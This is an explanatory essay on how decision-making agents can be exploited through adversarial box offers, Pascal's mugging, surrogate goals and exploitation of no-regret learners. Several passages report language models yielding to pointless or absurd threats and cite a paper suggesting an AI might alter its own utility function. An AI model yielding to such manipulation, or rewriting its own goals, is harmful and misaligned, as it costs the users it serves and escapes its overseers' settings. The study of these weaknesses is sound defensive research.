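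The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, not just 75%, by adjusting the prize. The threshold is 50% because a CDT buyer always buys one of the two boxes, so random guessing would be right half the time. If the seller's accuracy is ½ + *ε*, the prize should be more than $2, so that the buyer still wants a box, but less than $2/(1 − 2*ε*), so that the seller still makes money. At 51% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.04, and a prize of $2.02 earns her about one cent per dollar of sales.

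### A game with the same structure

Rock-paper-scissors has much the same structure, and some programs can already predict how people play it. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online bot that guesses its opponent's next move from earlier moves and data on other players. According to figures from October 2020, the bot had 61% more wins than losses over roughly 2.2 million rounds.

Suppose the bot's operator paid players $1.20 for each win and charged them $1 for each loss. Whatever move the bot makes, one of the player's three throws wins $1.20, one loses $1 and one draws, so the three average a gain of about 7 cents. Whatever a CDT player believes about the bot's next move, he therefore expects at least one throw to earn him about 7 cents or more, and he plays. If a third of the rounds are draws, a bot with that record wins about 41% of rounds and loses about 26%. The player then loses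 an average of about 10 cents a round, even though the odds look generous and he was free not to play.

The bot relies only on people falling into patterns when they are trying not to, and its record suggests that many do. It has no copy of the player's mind and no special access to him. A player who could throw at random would win as often as he lost and make about 7 cents a round at the same odds.

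### Paying to avoid one's own choice

An average loss of 25 cents may not convince a defender of CDT, because the two theories have different rules for calculating an expected result. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a version in which the buyer is certain to lose.

They considered letting him return the box for a small fee, which he would pay as soon as he regretted the purchase. But a buyer who foresaw this might not buy a box at all, just as a candidate with foresight leaves the dean's circle early. So they put the fee before the sale, as in Gustafsson's second pump.

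In this version the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one. He is not yet choosing a box, so he forecasts the purchase as an onlooker would. He expects to pay $1 for a 25% chance of $3, which loses him 25 cents on average. Paying 20 cents to avoid the purchase therefore looks to him like a saving, even though he could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

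This is a Dutch book because the buyer's loss no longer depends on what is in the boxes. One might object that the seller should not know more than the buyer, and this seller knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them over closed, so the seller would know no more about the contents than the buyer.

The seller gets 20 cents from the opt-out instead of an average of 25 from the boxes, so she would rather the buyer turned down the opt-out. An agent that followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents, which suggests that the mistake is Tuesday's purchase.

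### Could the buyer toss a coin?

A buyer who chose his box by flipping a fair coin would get a full box at least half the time and gain at least 50 cents on average. The original case assumes he can't do this, and defenders of CDT may fairly ask why.

Part of the reply is that CDT doesn't require the buyer to toss the coin. He is willing to toss it when the two boxes look equally good, but he never strictly prefers that to picking one. A buyer who settles ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and the seller can predict him perfectly.

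If buyers toss coins, the seller can change her rule and leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts a random choice. She may not be able to foresee how the coin will land, but she can predict the decision to toss it as well as any other decision. This doesn't reliably make her money, because the original argument depended on the buyer knowing that at least one box was full. If he now suspects that she expected him to toss a coin, he will think both boxes are probably empty and keep his dollar.

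Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest two fixes. First, the seller can watch the buyer and take the money out if she sees him choose at random. Tossing the coin then *causes* him to lose the prize, so a CDT buyer won't do it, and he is back in the original case. Second, she can raise the prize to make up for his suspicions. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, a prize of more than $10 will still get him to buy. But to profit with a prize that large, she has to be sure that fewer than one in ten of the boxes she sells contain it, so she needs a much better predictor than in the original case.

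These repairs also make the seller less like an ordinary seller. In the original case she responds only to what the buyer does, but here she punishes him for how he chooses. Someone could reasonably object that a fair problem should depend only on which box the buyer buys.

*When to take one box, when to take two* raises a deeper doubt about forbidding random choice, using a two-stage variant of Newcomb's problem. A display shows the agent's current choice, a button switches it, and a hidden timer eventually makes the displayed choice final. As soon as a CDT agent leans towards one option, the other looks better, so it keeps pressing the button, and the result depends on exactly when the timer runs out. If CDT reasoning itself produces random choices in unstable cases, then forbidding random choice means forbidding CDT. The paper leaves open whether this argument also applies to the Adversarial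 Offer.

Wavering may well make a person unpredictable if he has hours to think and the seller knows only his age and education. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly, however much it wavers, because a copy will waver in the same way and choose the same box. If causal decision theory required unpredictability, such a program could not follow it at all, a conclusion they find unsatisfactory.

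### Choosing only what stays best

Ratification is Jeffrey's check that an act still looks best once the agent has decided on it, and it also has a version for CDT. A buyer who made only choices that passed this check would never buy a box he already expected to regret.

None of the buyer's three options passes this test, because he would prefer a different one once he knew which he was going to choose. If he is going to buy box 1, the money is probably in box 2, and if he is going to buy box 2, it is probably in box 1. If he is going to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should buy one. Tossing a fair coin to choose a box passes, and makes him money, if the seller can't predict how the coin will land. But if she leaves both boxes empty when she expects a coin toss, a buyer who knows he will toss a coin would rather not buy, so this option fails too. He could try to hide that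 he is choosing at random, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that assuming he can always do so is much like assuming that problems like Newcomb's can't occur.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a version of CDT along these lines and denies that it leads to the Dutch book. On his view, an option has to be best according to the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, not its beliefs before deliberating. On Tuesday, the buyer can't rationally take either box or decline, so he should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how that indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average. He then has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday, and he does better than an EDT buyer, who gets nothing.

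If she *can* foresee it, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz finds it intuitively better to buy nothing than to buy a box, which would leave her nothing to escape from on Monday. He can also understand the view that rationality gives no verdict here, so that no option is permitted or forbidden. On that view, a buyer who expected to buy a box anyway would be right to pay the 20 cents, but CDT would not have approved the purchase that made paying sensible.

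Schwarz's reply answers the charge that CDT approves a series of choices that add up to a sure loss, but it does much less to protect a buyer whom the seller can predict. A program has to output something on Tuesday, and if its decision rule doesn't settle what to do, the output depends on the rest of the code. A seller with a copy of the code can still predict that output and fill the boxes accordingly. So the reply protects the buyer's money only if the program declines by default or has a source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

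Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. An agent must take one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the circle A, B, C, A. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a $100 debt in the box before it. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it expects to swap, A probably contains the debt and B nothing. If it expects to stay, A is probably empty and B probably contains $100. Either way, B is probably worth $100 more than A, so swapping seems worth $60. With a perfect predictor, a CDT agent always loses $60, while an EDT agent stays put and breaks even.

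This fails the test for information-only leverage, though it looks like a money pump with a single swap. The agent has to take a box, and the predictor has already put a debt in the box of anyone she expects to swap. Given that debt, refusing to swap would cost $100 instead of $60. Schwarz similarly argues that the set-up is biased against CDT agents, because their boxes contain debts while EDT agents' boxes are empty. His argument doesn't apply to the Adversarial Offer, where a buyer can always leave with what he brought.

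### More cautious buyers

A defender of CDT could instead assume that the buyer is risk-averse. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon, 2025) tries this on a closely related case, the Frustrater. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A predictor has put the whole $100 in the box she expected the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expected it to take the envelope. Whatever the agent believes, the expected values of the two boxes average $50, so a risk-neutral CDT agent never takes the envelope. Solomon finds that letting the agent revise its beliefs as it deliberates doesn't change this.

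An agent that gives less weight to better outcomes can end up taking the envelope. In Solomon's example, the agent squares the probability of doing at least as well as each better outcome, so a 50% chance counts as 25%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to choose the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, a box is worth $31.25 to it, and it takes the envelope.

The same weighting would help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer. A buyer who thought each box had a 50% chance of containing $3 would value it at 75 cents and decline. To be sure of a sale, the seller would have to raise the prize above $4, and at 75% accuracy she would then lose money. A more accurate seller could still profit. Caution also doesn't make the buyer's choice stable. Once he is sure that he will decline, he must believe that both boxes are at least 75% likely to be full. Even with the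 cautious weighting, each is then worth at least $1.69, so he is again tempted to buy.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different change, in which the buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one. On one set box 1 is probably empty, and on another box 2 is. He judges each purchase by the set that makes it look worst, so he buys nothing, yet he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. However, he will sometimes refuse two opposite bets even though at least one of them must be favourable on any single set of probabilities. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept one of such a pair, but the buyer loses money in the Adversarial Offer by doing so.

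### EDT agents pay such fees too

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. An EDT buyer avoids it without any of these repairs, but an EDT agent pays the sender of the termite letter, and in Optional Newcomb it pays money to avoid its own later choice. Wells describes a case that is nearly the reverse of the Adversarial Offer with an opt-out.

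A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has foreseen which it will do and has set a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and she expected the agent to take it for free, and off if the box contains the bill and she expected the agent to pay. Otherwise she set the light at random. Before choosing, the agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 not to look.

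Suppose an EDT agent looks and sees that the light is on. If it pays for the box, the predictor probably foresaw this, and in that case the light could be on only if the box contained the cheque. If the light is off, taking the box for free would be a sign that the box contains the bill. So the agent pays $3,000 either way. Before looking, it knows that this payment would be a waste of money, so it pays $2,000 to keep itself from making it. It loses an average of $1,000 a round. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. Wells argues that the comparison is fair because a coin toss alone determines what is in the box, so both agents have the same opportunities.

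Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that EDT agents change their minds in similar ways, but think CDT's inconsistency is harder to excuse. When an EDT agent sees what is in a transparent box, its choice stops being evidence about the contents, so it has some reason to judge the choice differently. The CDT buyer learns nothing and loses no influence over the boxes between Monday and Tuesday. He judges the purchase differently only because it has become his present choice. This is a good argument against calling the two theories equally inconsistent, but the EDT agent still loses $2,000.

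An adversary has to know which kind of agent it is dealing with, because a CDT agent ignores the termite letter and an EDT agent refuses to buy either box. Selling boxes may be the better business, because every new letter needs a new danger. The seller needs only some money to put in the boxes and predictions slightly better than chance. If she predicts from a copy of a CDT buyer's code, she can sell him another box every day. If she predicted from his past purchases instead, even a CDT buyer would have a reason to change his habits, because what he bought today would affect her prediction tomorrow.

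## Why would an agent give in to a threat or promise with nothing behind it?

The seller of the two boxes needs money to put in them, and the sender of the termite letter has to be honest. But a swindler needs no money, private information or honesty to profit from an agent that weighs every claim by multiplying its probability by what is at stake.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue set in a dark alley. A mugger demands Blaise Pascal's wallet and threatens to shoot him, but has forgotten his gun. He instead offers to repay Pascal the next day with many times the 10 livres in the wallet. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back. At those odds, a promise of 20,000 livres would be worth 20 livres on average, so the mugger promises that. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts the mugger has that much money and thinks repayment is now much less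 likely.

So far Pascal is safe, because his trust shrinks as the promises grow. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger would keep any promise he made, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). To Pascal 10 livres are worth one happy day, and each extra happy day is worth as much as the one before, with no upper limit. The mugger then does the sums:

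1. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth one happy day on average. That is what the wallet is worth, so the deal would be fair.
2. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days instead, which are worth 100 on average.
3. After subtracting the wallet, Pascal expects to gain 99 happy days, and he hands it over.

The mugger first asks Pascal for a single probability that covers every possible promise, then chooses what to promise. An agent like Pascal gives up something worth *c* for a probability *p* of getting *N* whenever *pN* is greater than *c*. If *p* stays fixed, the mugger can always make *N* large enough for Pascal to accept. The deal counts as information-only leverage because Pascal could have walked away with his wallet.

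### Why more scepticism isn't enough

The problem got its name from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post in which a stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given $5. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

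Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that uses a formal version of Occam's razor to give each hypothesis a starting probability of about 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the number of bits needed to specify it. His follow-up, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), gives some figures. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts with a probability of about one in a million. If the stranger claimed he could save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, a story that took more than 332 bits to specify would bring the expected number of lives saved below one. But the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A few more symbols can turn 10¹⁰⁰ into a number with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and no story that fits into a conversation is complex enough to offset that.

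By this standard, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real difficulty. He would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸, which is low enough to turn down an offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days. However, a lower probability would not have protected Bostrom's Pascal, because the mugger would have promised more.

Some readers of the 2007 post objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if he *did* get the $5, so the two possibilities cancel out. Others replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The objection works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal, because any difference between them is multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3.

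The same arithmetic causes trouble even without a mugger. If the possible stakes grow faster than their probabilities shrink, an agent that sums an act's expected value over all hypotheses never reaches a stable total. It might refuse the mugger because some other remote possibility seemed a better use of the $5. That wouldn't make it much safer, since anyone could make up another possibility.

### What it costs to refuse

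*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the problem to an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. Someone claims to control the universe and threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the AI hands over a few resources. According to the paper, a 10⁻¹² probability that the threat is real could be enough to make the AI comply. The paper suggests that the AI might change its own utility function to become immune, for example by capping the utility of any outcome.

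Suppose nothing could be worth more to Pascal than ten billion years of happy life. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, even the mugger's best promise is worth less than a thousandth of a happy day, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But if he found the story believable enough to give it odds of 1 in a trillion, the same promise would be worth about 3.7 happy days and he would pay. A limit on how much the agent can value any outcome protects it only if the limit is low enough that the agent would refuse even the most convincing story a swindler can tell.

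Such a limit also has odd effects on other choices. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. An agent whose limit is close to ten billion years prefers the first gamble, because the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away. The value of helping people now could also depend on how many good lives have been lived in distant galaxies, since those lives may already have brought the total close to the limit.

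To resist a threat like the one in Yudkowsky's post, an agent needs a lower limit on how bad it can judge an outcome to be. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to accept than an upper limit, because extra years of suffering do not seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering.

Another way to refuse is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. But it is hard to say what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of ten years of happy life could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and an agent that treated them as separate outcomes would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by having the agent ignore only the most extreme outcomes, good or bad, except to break ties. Even then, if the threshold is 0.00001, the agent would give up any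 certain reward for a large enough prize with a probability of 0.000011. An adversary who knows the threshold can therefore tell a less extravagant story whose probability just exceeds it. The agent would also rather save one life with a probability just above the threshold than 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that drawbacks like these are unavoidable. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for one with about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the man's ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night. He must either refuse a vast gain at some point because of a tiny extra risk, accept that the last ticket is better than the first, or deny that a series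 of improvements adds up to an improvement. The third option risks the cyclic preferences that the dean's money pump exploits.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) weakens the rule of choice instead. It requires an agent to choose one option over another only if the first stochastically dominates the second, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Tarsney shows that when an agent is already very uncertain about how much value the world contains, this rule requires many of the same choices as maximising expected value. It does not require gambles that depend on sufficiently tiny chances of extreme payoffs, so the agent may keep its wallet. But the rule also permits paying, because paying gives a slightly better chance of the very best outcome. As with Schwarz's undecided buyer, the rest of the program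 then determines whether the agent pays.

### Making large claims harder to believe

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the agent should change its beliefs instead of its values. If the fate of *N* people depends on one decision, very few of them can be the person who makes it. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a randomly chosen person is in such a position at no more than about 100 in *N*. Multiplying this by *N* gives at most about 100 people, however large a number the mugger names, and the complexity of his story makes the expected number much smaller.

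The drawback is that some claims become impossible to believe. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger answers a refusal by tearing a hole in the sky, and the agent still insists that the mugger can't save as many people as he claims. Overcoming a starting probability of one in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) would take about 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, more than any human brain could take in. For the same reason, the agent would have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

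This matters less for numbers that fit into the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and that people now on Earth might determine whether it does. Hanson's argument gives this a starting probability of around 10⁻⁶⁸, which takes only about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky finds the resulting state of mind odd, but sees no better option than combining Hanson's penalty with the one for complexity. Whether Hanson's argument helps Bostrom's Pascal is less clear, because it is about having power over many other people, and the mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself.

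A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 post made a more practical objection, that if a person took such threats seriously, anyone could manipulate him by naming a big enough number, and others would hear about it. This doesn't give an agent with unlimited utilities a reason to refuse, because losing everything it owns to later muggers would still be trivial compared with 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths.

Considering its own reputation can help an agent whose utilities have a limit. Take the Pascal who gives the story odds of one in a trillion and values the promise at 3.7 happy days. If his reputation for paying made false approaches four times as common, each approach would be about a quarter as likely to be genuine, and the promise would be worth less than the wallet. He has to know about his reputation to reason this way, and a language model that starts every conversation without a memory can't tell whether it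 has a reputation for paying.

### Threats that would harm nobody

Language models don't have to calculate expected utilities to give in to an empty threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested models on 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user whom the model is advising. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people checked each one twice. Every scenario has three versions of the threat. In an example that the researchers gave GPT-4 to imitate, an airline tells Miami's airport to cut its landing fees by $30,000, or else it will do one of the following:

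- cancel a route, which would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million;
- burn $100,000 of its own money;
- spend $100,000 on cutting up pineapples that nobody will use.

Only the first threat could hurt the airport. The airport loses nothing by ignoring the other two, so an airline that profits from them has information-only leverage. Unlike the threat in Pascal's mugging, these are threats the airline could easily carry out, but the airport has no reason to care if it does. In a bluff, the threatened act would do harm, but the sender can't or won't carry it out, as when a negotiator invents a penalty for refusing a deal.

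Oesterheld and colleagues report that in preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as much as to the real ones, though they don't give a percentage. They suspect the cause is the training text, in which people rarely make threats without a reason. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread unless they are paid $100, the other person probably has some reason not to want the bread baked. A model that has learned from such stories may take the threat itself as evidence that the threatened act would be bad.

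This weakness interfered with the researchers' main experiment, which wasn't meant to measure it. The researchers therefore told the models never to give in to silly or harmless threats, with examples such as a protester who threatens to stop watering his own houseplants. Other models never gave in to any threat, so the instructions also said to give in when a threat was credible and severe enough. The rates at which the models gave in during the main experiment therefore partly reflect these instructions.

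The models were also fairly old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But more recent experiments at Microsoft suggest that the problem persists. In them, automatically generated messages that people would find absurd reliably worked on AI agents.

### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

The main experiment was about *surrogate goals*, which make use of an agent's willingness to respond to a harmless threat. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) imagines that Alice fears death threats, so she makes herself care as much about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as about staying alive. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and Alice is still alive.

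The airport could similarly give its AI agent the goal of preventing the airline from burning money. The agent should treat a threat to burn $100,000 exactly as it would a threat to spend $100,000 on cancelling the route. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 80% of the time, and the airline always carries out its threat when the agent refuses.

| Average result per threat | Threat to cancel the route | Threat to burn money |
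|---|---|---|
| Airport's loss from giving in | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Airport's loss when the airline carries out the threat | $1,300,000 | nothing |
| Airline's gain after its own costs | $4,000 | $4,000 |

The surrogate goal saves the airport an average of $1.3 million, but the airline makes just as much money as before. Baumann acknowledges that the method doesn't stop an extortionist from gaining resources. The goal replaces a threat that could hurt the airport with one that works only through its agent's response. This helps the airport if it would otherwise face real threats, but if nobody was going to threaten it, the goal only gives strangers a new way to take its money.

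Making the agent less willing to give in to the harmless threat would give the airline a reason to go back to the real one. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive to the extortionist as they were before. If the goal made threats less profitable, extortionists might punish agents for adopting it, and if it made threats more profitable, extortionists would make more of them.

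The other side also has to believe that the agent has the goal. Once Alice cares about the sphere, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who finds out can use it against her. Baumann thinks this may be less of a problem for AI systems, since a threatener could check an agent's goals by running a faithful simulation of it. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

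### Can a language model learn the right response?

Oesterheld and colleagues tried three main ways of giving a model the goal of preventing a threatener from burning money. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea and gave labelled examples of threats that did and didn't involve burning money.

The second was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers collected a model's responses to the ordinary threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to the matching threats to burn money. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own responses than from those of the more capable GPT-4.

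The third method has three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. The model decides whether someone is threatening to burn their own money.
2. If so, it rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat of the same cost, such as spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant.
3. It responds to the rewritten scenario without seeing the original.

The separation matters because a model may be less likely to give in if it has information showing that the threat is harmless. In the third step, the model receives only what looks like an ordinary threat.

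The researchers sampled 20 responses to each version of a scenario and compared how often the model gave in to threats to burn money with how often it had originally given in to real threats. They also used 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody made a threat, such as when an artist planned to burn banknotes. A model with the right surrogate goal should behave in these cases as it did before.

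| Method | Match with the intended response to threats | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | best | 9% |
| Three steps | close second | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompt alone | much worse | just over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |

The three-step method did best overall. With threats it did almost as well as fine-tuning, and it interfered less with everything else. It also had little or no effect on the models' scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, whereas the prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because it refused more questions. The method didn't work well with GPT-3.5, which often refused to rewrite the threats, leaving usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

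The tests gave the models two options, to give in or not, and used fixed threats instead of an opponent that could change its approach. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat. They also point out that a real target may have more than two options. A business threatened with negative advertising could run a positive campaign, but it isn't clear what the matching response would be if the other side threatened to burn its money.

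## How are agents that learn from experience led into losses?

The CDT buyer who keeps paying $1 for boxes worth 75 cents would lose less if he learned from his results. Many programs learn this way, by recording how well each option turned out. A seller who knows a program's learning rule can still exploit the program, by working out what it will have learned after any series of offers and choosing the early offers to shape what it learns.

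### What a no-regret learner guarantees

Researchers often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by sticking to the best single option all along. If option *i* pays *r*(*i*, *t*) in round *t*, and the algorithm chooses option *c*(*t*) in that round, then

Regret = max over *i* of Σ *r*(*i*, *t*) − Σ *r*(*c*(*t*), *t*)

Suppose an algorithm earns $40 over 100 rounds. Choosing option A every time would have earned $45, and choosing option B every time would have earned $30. The algorithm's regret is $5, or 5 cents a round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose expected regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent sets the payoffs.

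*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee low regret, because an opponent who can predict its next choice can make that option pay nothing and all the others pay in full. The standard algorithms therefore choose at random but favour options that have paid well. One of them, exponential weights, increases an option's weight each time it pays and picks each option with a probability proportional to its weight. With ten options that pay between nothing and $1, its average regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 3 cents a round.

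Choosing at random makes a learner hard to predict only while its options have similar total payoffs so far. Exponential weights and several other popular algorithms are *mean-based*, meaning they almost never choose an option whose total is clearly below the best one's. Formally, if option *i*'s total is more than *γT* below another option's, the algorithm chooses *i* with probability at most *γ*, where *T* is the number of rounds and *γ* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. An adversary that controls the payoffs can therefore add up the same totals and predict a mean-based learner's choice in most rounds.

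Advertisers bid for space on search engines many times a day, and some leave the bidding to software. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that bidders on Microsoft's search engine Bing behave largely like no-regret learners, and ask how much a seller could earn from such a buyer.

### Free items now, high prices later

In the main example, a seller offers the same buyer one item per round. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter, for an average of 50 cents. The buyer knows what the current item is worth and can either bid $1 or bid nothing, which costs nothing but doesn't win the item. A $1 bid always wins, but the seller decides how much of that dollar to charge.

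Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. The seller gives the item away for the first 600 and charges the full $1 for the rest. The buyer runs a mean-based algorithm. For each value, it records what each bid would have earned so far if every item had been worth that much.

| Value of the item | Record of the $1 bid after round 600 | Change per round afterwards | When the record falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
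| 25 cents | +$150 | −75 cents | round 800 |
| 50 cents | +$300 | −50 cents | round 1,200 |
| $1 | +$600 | none | never |

The bid of nothing always has a record of zero, so the buyer bids $1 for as long as that bid's record is positive. The sale then goes as follows:

1. In rounds 1 to 600, the buyer takes every item for free and the seller earns nothing.
2. In rounds 601 to 800, all three records are still positive. The buyer pays $1 for every item, including those worth 25 cents, and the seller earns $200.
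3. In rounds 801 to 1,200, the buyer no longer bids for the 25-cent items but still pays $1 for the others. These come up half the time, so the seller earns another $200.

The seller makes $400. The best constant price, such as 25 cents, would have made $300 from a buyer who reasoned perfectly. The buyer gains $300 from the free items, then loses $150 of it, which it could have kept by bidding nothing from round 601 onwards.

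Yet the buyer has practically no regret, because regret only compares its results with what it would have earned by making the same bid every time. On the 50-cent items, the buyer earned nothing overall, and it would also have earned nothing by always bidding $1 or never bidding.

When the price goes up, the buyer can't tell whether the high prices will last or are a brief exception. Braverman and colleagues argue that the need to stop buying is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan.

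### Taking the whole surplus

With more bids to choose from, the seller can do better still. Each bid gets its own free period followed by an expensive one. The seller times these periods so that the buyer takes the item in every round, whatever it is worth, and has used up nearly all its gains by the end. Braverman and colleagues prove that against any mean-based buyer this brings in at least

(1 − *ε*) · *T* · (average value of the item) − a term that becomes negligible per round

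for any *ε* above zero, however small. In the example, that is almost $600, the full value of all 1,200 items to the buyer. The seller can fix the whole schedule before the first round, and the same schedule works however the buyer's values are distributed. It needs to know what kind of algorithm the buyer uses, but it doesn't need to watch the buyer's bids.

The buyer could have bid nothing throughout and lost nothing, so this is information-only leverage. Always bidding nothing is also one of the fixed options against which regret is measured, so a no-regret buyer can't end up much worse off than if it had never taken part. Over the whole run, it has only made a very bad bargain. In the late rounds, though, it is being exploited, because it pays $1 for items that are worth less than that to it when it could refuse.

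Full extraction also requires a buyer willing to bid more than the item is worth. Many real auction formats give bidders no reason to do that, and a sensible program would rule it out. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller still has an advantage over a buyer that never overbids. In the same example, the seller accepts only bids of 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and then accepts 25 cents as well, always charging what the buyer bids. When an item is worth $1, the higher bid earns the buyer 50 cents a round from the start. The lower bid earns 75 cents a round from round 401, but its total catches up only in round 1,200. So the buyer keeps paying 50 cents for $1 items it could get for 25. The seller earns $350, and the buyer doesn't lose money in any round.

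### Judging each choice by its own rounds

The buyer's mistake was to favour a bid for its past gains after it had stopped being profitable. Braverman and colleagues propose an algorithm that also compares the buyer's results with what the buyer would have earned by bidding as if the item were worth less. For 50-cent items, this comparison would show that the rule for 25-cent items had done better by giving up at round 800. Against this algorithm, no selling strategy earns noticeably more per round than charging the best constant price.

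*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extends the analysis from auctions to games in general. One player, the optimiser, knows that the other, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The benchmark is the optimiser's Stackelberg value, the most it could earn per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a randomised one, and having the learner play its best reply.

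The learner's protection is a stricter standard called swap regret. To calculate it, take all the rounds in which the learner chose a particular option and ask how much more a single replacement would have earned in just those rounds. Then do the same for every other option and add up the results:

Swap regret = max over *f* of Σ [*r*(*f*(*c*(*t*)), *t*) − *r*(*c*(*t*), *t*)]

Here *f* is a rule that assigns a replacement to each option, such as "whenever you chose Right, choose Middle instead".

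A game from Deng and colleagues shows the difference. Each cell below lists the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimiser plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is zero. It would like to play Bottom against Right, but a learner that expected it to play Bottom more than half the time would choose Middle.

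Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. At halfway, a mean-based learner's totals are +50 for Left, −500 for Middle and zero for Right. After the switch, Left's total falls to zero within 50 rounds. Middle now has the highest payoff per round, but its total doesn't get back to zero until the end of the game. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 2 in each, averaging about 0.9 a round over the whole game.

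The learner ends up with nothing. It has no ordinary regret, because no single option would have earned more over all 1,000 rounds. But its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 from Middle in every round it chose Right. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret in effect starts a new tally when it switches to Right. That tally leaves out Middle's old losses, so Middle soon looks better and the scheme fails.

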